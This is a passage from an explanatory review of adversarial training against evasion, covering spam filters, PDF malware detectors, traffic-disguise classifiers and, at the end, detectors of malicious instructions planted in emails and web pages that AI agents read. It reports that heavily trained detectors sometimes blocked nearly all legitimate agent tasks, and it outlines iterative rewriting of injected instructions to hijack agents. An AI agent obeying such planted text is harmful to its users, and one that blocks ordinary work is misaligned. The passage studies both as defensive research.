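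In some tasks, Ke and colleagues reversed each of the filter's decisions with a probability of 10%. That alone would have lowered the share of blocked submissions from 77% to about 72%, yet the share rose to 82%. The participants evidently found it harder to learn how the filter made its decisions. However, such a filter also blocks 10% of the legitimate emails it would otherwise let through.

This noisy filter was also harder to evade when it used a larger share of the email's words as features. In the paper's regression, raising that share by ten percentage points multiplies the odds of a block by about 2.2. This fits the earlier finding that a filter with few features is easier to evade.

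Ke and colleagues also built a model of how the participants edited emails. Li and colleagues used it as the attack oracle in RAD, trained filters on Enron emails, and tested them on the participants' real submissions. The retrained filter was much more robust than the ordinary one. The participants were far less effective than the optimized attacks in the other experiments, so Li and colleagues conclude that automated attacks probably overestimate the risk in many settings.

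The test shows that RAD can work with a learned model of human behaviour in place of an optimizing attacker, but it is weak evidence about real spammers. The participants wrote their emails to evade Ke and colleagues' filter and had no chance to respond to the retrained one. The model of their behaviour also came from the same experiment as the test emails.

The sample is small too, because all the submissions are versions of the same ten emails. If a filter caught every version of all ten, and the ten were a random sample of spam, the defender could be 95% confident only that it would do as well on at least 74% of spam emails. Professional spammers may also make more than 20 attempts and have more than five dollars at stake.

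### Feature vectors and working files

The oracle in most of these experiments changes a feature vector, but a real attacker has to produce a working email or file. McFadden and colleagues call this the inverse mapping problem. Extracting features from a program discards information, so an attacker can't directly turn a changed feature vector back into a program. A feasible attack avoids the problem by changing the file itself.

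Tong, Li and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether retraining on feature vectors protects against feasible attacks. They used four detectors of malicious PDF files, all of them SVMs:

- SL2013 has 6,087 yes-or-no features for structural paths through a PDF's tree of objects, like those of the verified PDF detector.
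- Hidost merges paths that have similar meanings, which leaves 961 features.
- PDFRate-R has 135 numerical features that describe content and metadata, such as the file size and the number of times certain keywords occur.
- PDFRate-B has the same 135 features but records only whether each value is zero.

The training data were 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless files. Tong and colleagues then retrained each detector with a variant of RAD, using two attacks. One was EvadeML, a feasible attack that edits PDF files automatically and runs each version in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to check that it is still malicious. To save time, they ran it on only 40 of the malicious training files in each round. The other was Li and colleagues' trade-off attack on feature vectors.

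They tested every detector by running EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table shows the percentage of files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 96 | 100 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 (none needed) | 100 |

With 100 test files, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not gaps as large as those for SL2013 and Hidost. Retraining SL2013 on EvadeML took ten rounds, after which the attack found no new evasive variants of the 40 files. This retraining barely affected accuracy on ordinary files. Retraining on feature vectors protected both structural detectors less. It also made Hidost miss more ordinary malware when false alarms had to stay below 1%.

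Modelling a more aggressive feature-vector attacker did not solve the problem. When Tong and colleagues reduced the attacker's penalty for changing features by 90%, SL2013 became only slightly more robust and clearly less accurate on ordinary files.

The model of the attacker was wrong in two ways. It penalized every added path, although a real attacker can add useless objects to a file with almost no effort. It also allowed the attacker to delete the script that does the damage, which changes the feature vector only slightly but leaves the file harmless.

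For PDFRate-R, retraining on feature vectors worked at least as well as retraining on EvadeML, though it reduced accuracy on ordinary files more. PDFRate-B needed no retraining, which Tong and colleagues call one of their great surprises. It may have needed none because an attacker can raise a keyword count by adding content, but can bring it to zero only by removing every occurrence.

### Conserved features

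Tong and colleagues call a yes-or-no feature conserved if changing it on its own breaks the malware. They found the conserved features of the structural detectors automatically:

1. Delete each object from a malicious file in turn, and run the rest of the file in the sandbox. If it is still malicious, the feature for that object is not conserved.
2. Replace each of the remaining candidates with an object from a harmless file, and run the result. If it is still malicious, drop that feature too.
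3. Combine the lists from all the files. Drop a feature, together with any that depend on it, if the files where it was not conserved outnumber those where it was by at least three to one.

This left eight features for SL2013 and seven for Hidost. A similar comparison gave four for PDFRate-B. About half of these features concern JavaScript. Others, such as the path to the pages, are common in harmless files too, but removing them can stop the script from working.

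Ordinary feature selection does not find the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues made a linear SVM choose only eight of SL2013's features, three were conserved. The SVM had to keep 510 features to include all the conserved ones. Many of the most predictive features reflect an attacker's carelessness, such as leaving out the author's name, and are easy to change.

A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false-alarm rate of 4%. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and changed the attack oracle so that it could no longer alter the conserved ones. Compared with retraining with the unrestricted oracle, this raised the robustness of SL2013 from 62% to 87% and that of Hidost from 70% to 100%, and it improved accuracy on ordinary files.

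The three-word spam filter shows why the restriction can help. Without the rule that "pills" has to stay, the trade-off attacker sends an email that contains only "meeting". RAD adds this email to the data as spam, but it has the same feature vector as a legitimate email with only "meeting", so every filter must misclassify one of the two. Such attacks also make "pills" look less useful for recognizing spam, even though they are impossible in practice because the seller cannot drop that word. Making the oracle keep "pills" prevents both problems.

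The choice of conserved features can greatly affect robustness. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, as a human expert might, SL2013 became 100% robust, but Hidost reached only 53%, lower than with no fixed features.

### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Tong and colleagues also tested the retrained detectors against five other attacks. The detectors retrained on EvadeML often failed. In most cases, MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, evaded them every time, but it never evaded the detectors retrained with conserved features fixed.

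Another attack exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extraction to hide the conserved features. A detector that used only those features caught none of the malware, and the version of PDFRate-R retrained on EvadeML caught about 30%. PDFRate-B, which had been retrained on feature vectors with the conserved features fixed, caught 98%. Retraining had evidently led it to use other signs of malware as well.

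The structural detectors did less well against an attack that inserts malicious code into harmless files, because the attack can place the code in paths that the detectors do not use as features. Retraining cannot make a detector respond to something its features leave out. Hidost was still almost 20 percentage points more robust against this attack when retrained with conserved features fixed than when it used only those features.

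Tong and colleagues see these results as favouring abstract attacker models. A feature-vector attacker can make many kinds of change, so training against it can also prepare a detector for attacks that nobody has tried yet. But the detector also loses accuracy by learning to resist files that could not exist, and an unrestricted abstract model can be a poor guide to what attackers really do, as the 62% and 70% results against EvadeML showed. Training on an actual attack avoids that loss of accuracy, but the detector may learn only the patterns specific to that attack.

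The comparison is not entirely fair to training on actual attacks. EvadeML used 40 files in each of ten rounds, so it added at most 400 examples to SL2013's training data, whereas the feature-vector attack could start from all 5,586 malicious files. Some of the broader protection may come from more varied examples. Tong and colleagues also never turned MalGAN's feature vectors into real PDF files, and the feature-vector attacker could add features in training too.

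Robustness against an abstract attack model can also fail to extend to other attacks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that adapt as malware changes over time, using PGD attacks of two sizes. Without adversarial training, the attacks always succeeded. Adversarial training helped against changes of about the size used in training, but not against larger ones. The most robust version had trained on attacks that closely approximated the test attack.

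*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that the solution should begin with the features. An attacker can add useless content to a program to change almost any feature that a detector extracts without running the program. This knowledge is available to the malware experts who design the features but not to a general-purpose learning algorithm.

Newer tests also treat the two kinds of attack separately. An Android malware competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) has one track for changes to feature vectors and another for feasible attacks. Both tracks allow up to 100 changed features. Detectors that flag more than 1% of harmless apps do not qualify.

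### Four rounds against disguised traffic

*NETGUISE* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested repeated retraining against an attacker who also adapts. The defender is a censor whose classifier identifies the application behind an encrypted connection from its first 30 packets. The attacker adds padding and delays so that traffic from a blocked application looks like traffic from a particular permitted one. In each round, the attacker trains a new attack generator. The censor then retrains the classifier from scratch on the original data and an equally large sample of the latest attacks, with their true labels.

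The evader's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after the first round of retraining, then to 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5% over the next three. Each drop was smaller than the one before. If every further drop were 0.59 times the previous one, as the last was, the rate would level off at about 39%.

The censor discarded the attacks from earlier rounds, so RAD's guarantee does not apply, and some old disguises may have started to work again. Less varied attacks were easier to stop. The success rates of two earlier methods fell from around 60% to about 17% after four rounds of retraining against them.

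Wu and colleagues warn that further retraining could block more legitimate traffic. Padding can make prohibited traffic closely resemble permitted traffic, so a classifier has to move its decision boundary closer to permitted traffic to catch the disguised traffic it still misses. The risk is greatest when the permitted application normally sends larger packets than the prohibited one, because padding alone can then make their packet sizes overlap.

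The evader in these four rounds was stronger than a real one because it knew all 30 packets before it changed the first. A live evader has to alter each packet without knowing what comes next. Against a classifier that was not retrained, this restriction lowered the evader's average success rate on the same dataset from 82.0% to 33.2%.

Giving the classifier more packets worked as well as retraining. The evader succeeded 43.6% of the time when the classifier used 50 packets and 26.1% when it used 100, and accuracy on ordinary traffic did not fall. But the evader still changed only the first 30 packets, and a real one could respond by disguising more of the connection. The censor also has to wait longer before it can block anything.

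Packet direction is the equivalent of a conserved feature here, because the evader cannot change it. A classifier that used only directions reduced evasion to 2.74%, but its F1 score on ordinary traffic fell from 97.2% to 41.5%. As with the PDF detectors, the features an attacker cannot change were not enough to classify ordinary inputs well.

### Malicious instructions in text

Safety classifiers for language models raise the same choice between abstract and feasible attacks. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages for a user may encounter instructions that an attacker has planted. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that removes sentences containing such instructions before the agent reads them. The detector classifies each sentence using its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and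 how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when that sentence is removed.

Two methods were used to harden the detector. The abstract method shifts the numbers that represent a malicious sentence, and the result may not correspond to any real text. The feasible method has a language model paraphrase each malicious instruction up to three times in each of seven styles. It creates these paraphrases once, before training, and does not adjust them to fool the detector. In both methods, a parameter α sets the weight of the attack examples in the training loss.

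The test used another language model to rewrite the malicious instructions over six rounds, based on feedback from attacks on the defended agent. The table shows the outcome on two benchmarks when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Detector | AgentDojo | AgentDyn (longer tasks) |
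|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 / 52.5 | 46.7 / 35.1 |
| No adversarial training | 57.6 / 8.0 | 36.7 / 8.6 |
| Shifted embeddings, α = 0.01 | 49.4 / 4.2 | 24.7 / 6.9 |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5 / 3.8 | 26.1 / 6.5 |
| Shifted embeddings, α = 0.05 | 44.0 / 2.1 | 7.0 / 2.9 |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 1.6 |

Most of the protection came from the detector itself, before any adversarial training. The two training methods gave almost the same trade-off, though training on paraphrases usually did slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on abstract attacks can prepare a detector for real text, and that other methods from the field, including certificates, might also work here.

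Training on paraphrases also protected against attacks that adapted to the detector, whereas training on EvadeML's attacks often gave no protection against new ones. The variety of the paraphrases may be one reason, since they did not come from a search against one particular classifier. But the test was also easier in one respect, because its attacks were rewritten instructions too and so resembled the training examples more than MalGAN's attacks resembled EvadeML's.

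On AgentDyn, adversarial training with α = 0.005 lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point but cut the share of completed tasks from 36.7% to below 27%. With α = 0.1 and paraphrases, the detector stopped the agent from completing any tasks, so a low attack success rate in that setting is little evidence of a good defence.

The trade-off also depended on the kind of task. On banking tasks, adversarial training made attacks much less successful with almost no loss of completed tasks. On tasks involving the software platform GitHub, it made attacks only modestly less successful, with a large loss of completed tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing α separately for each deployment, using test data from its own tasks.
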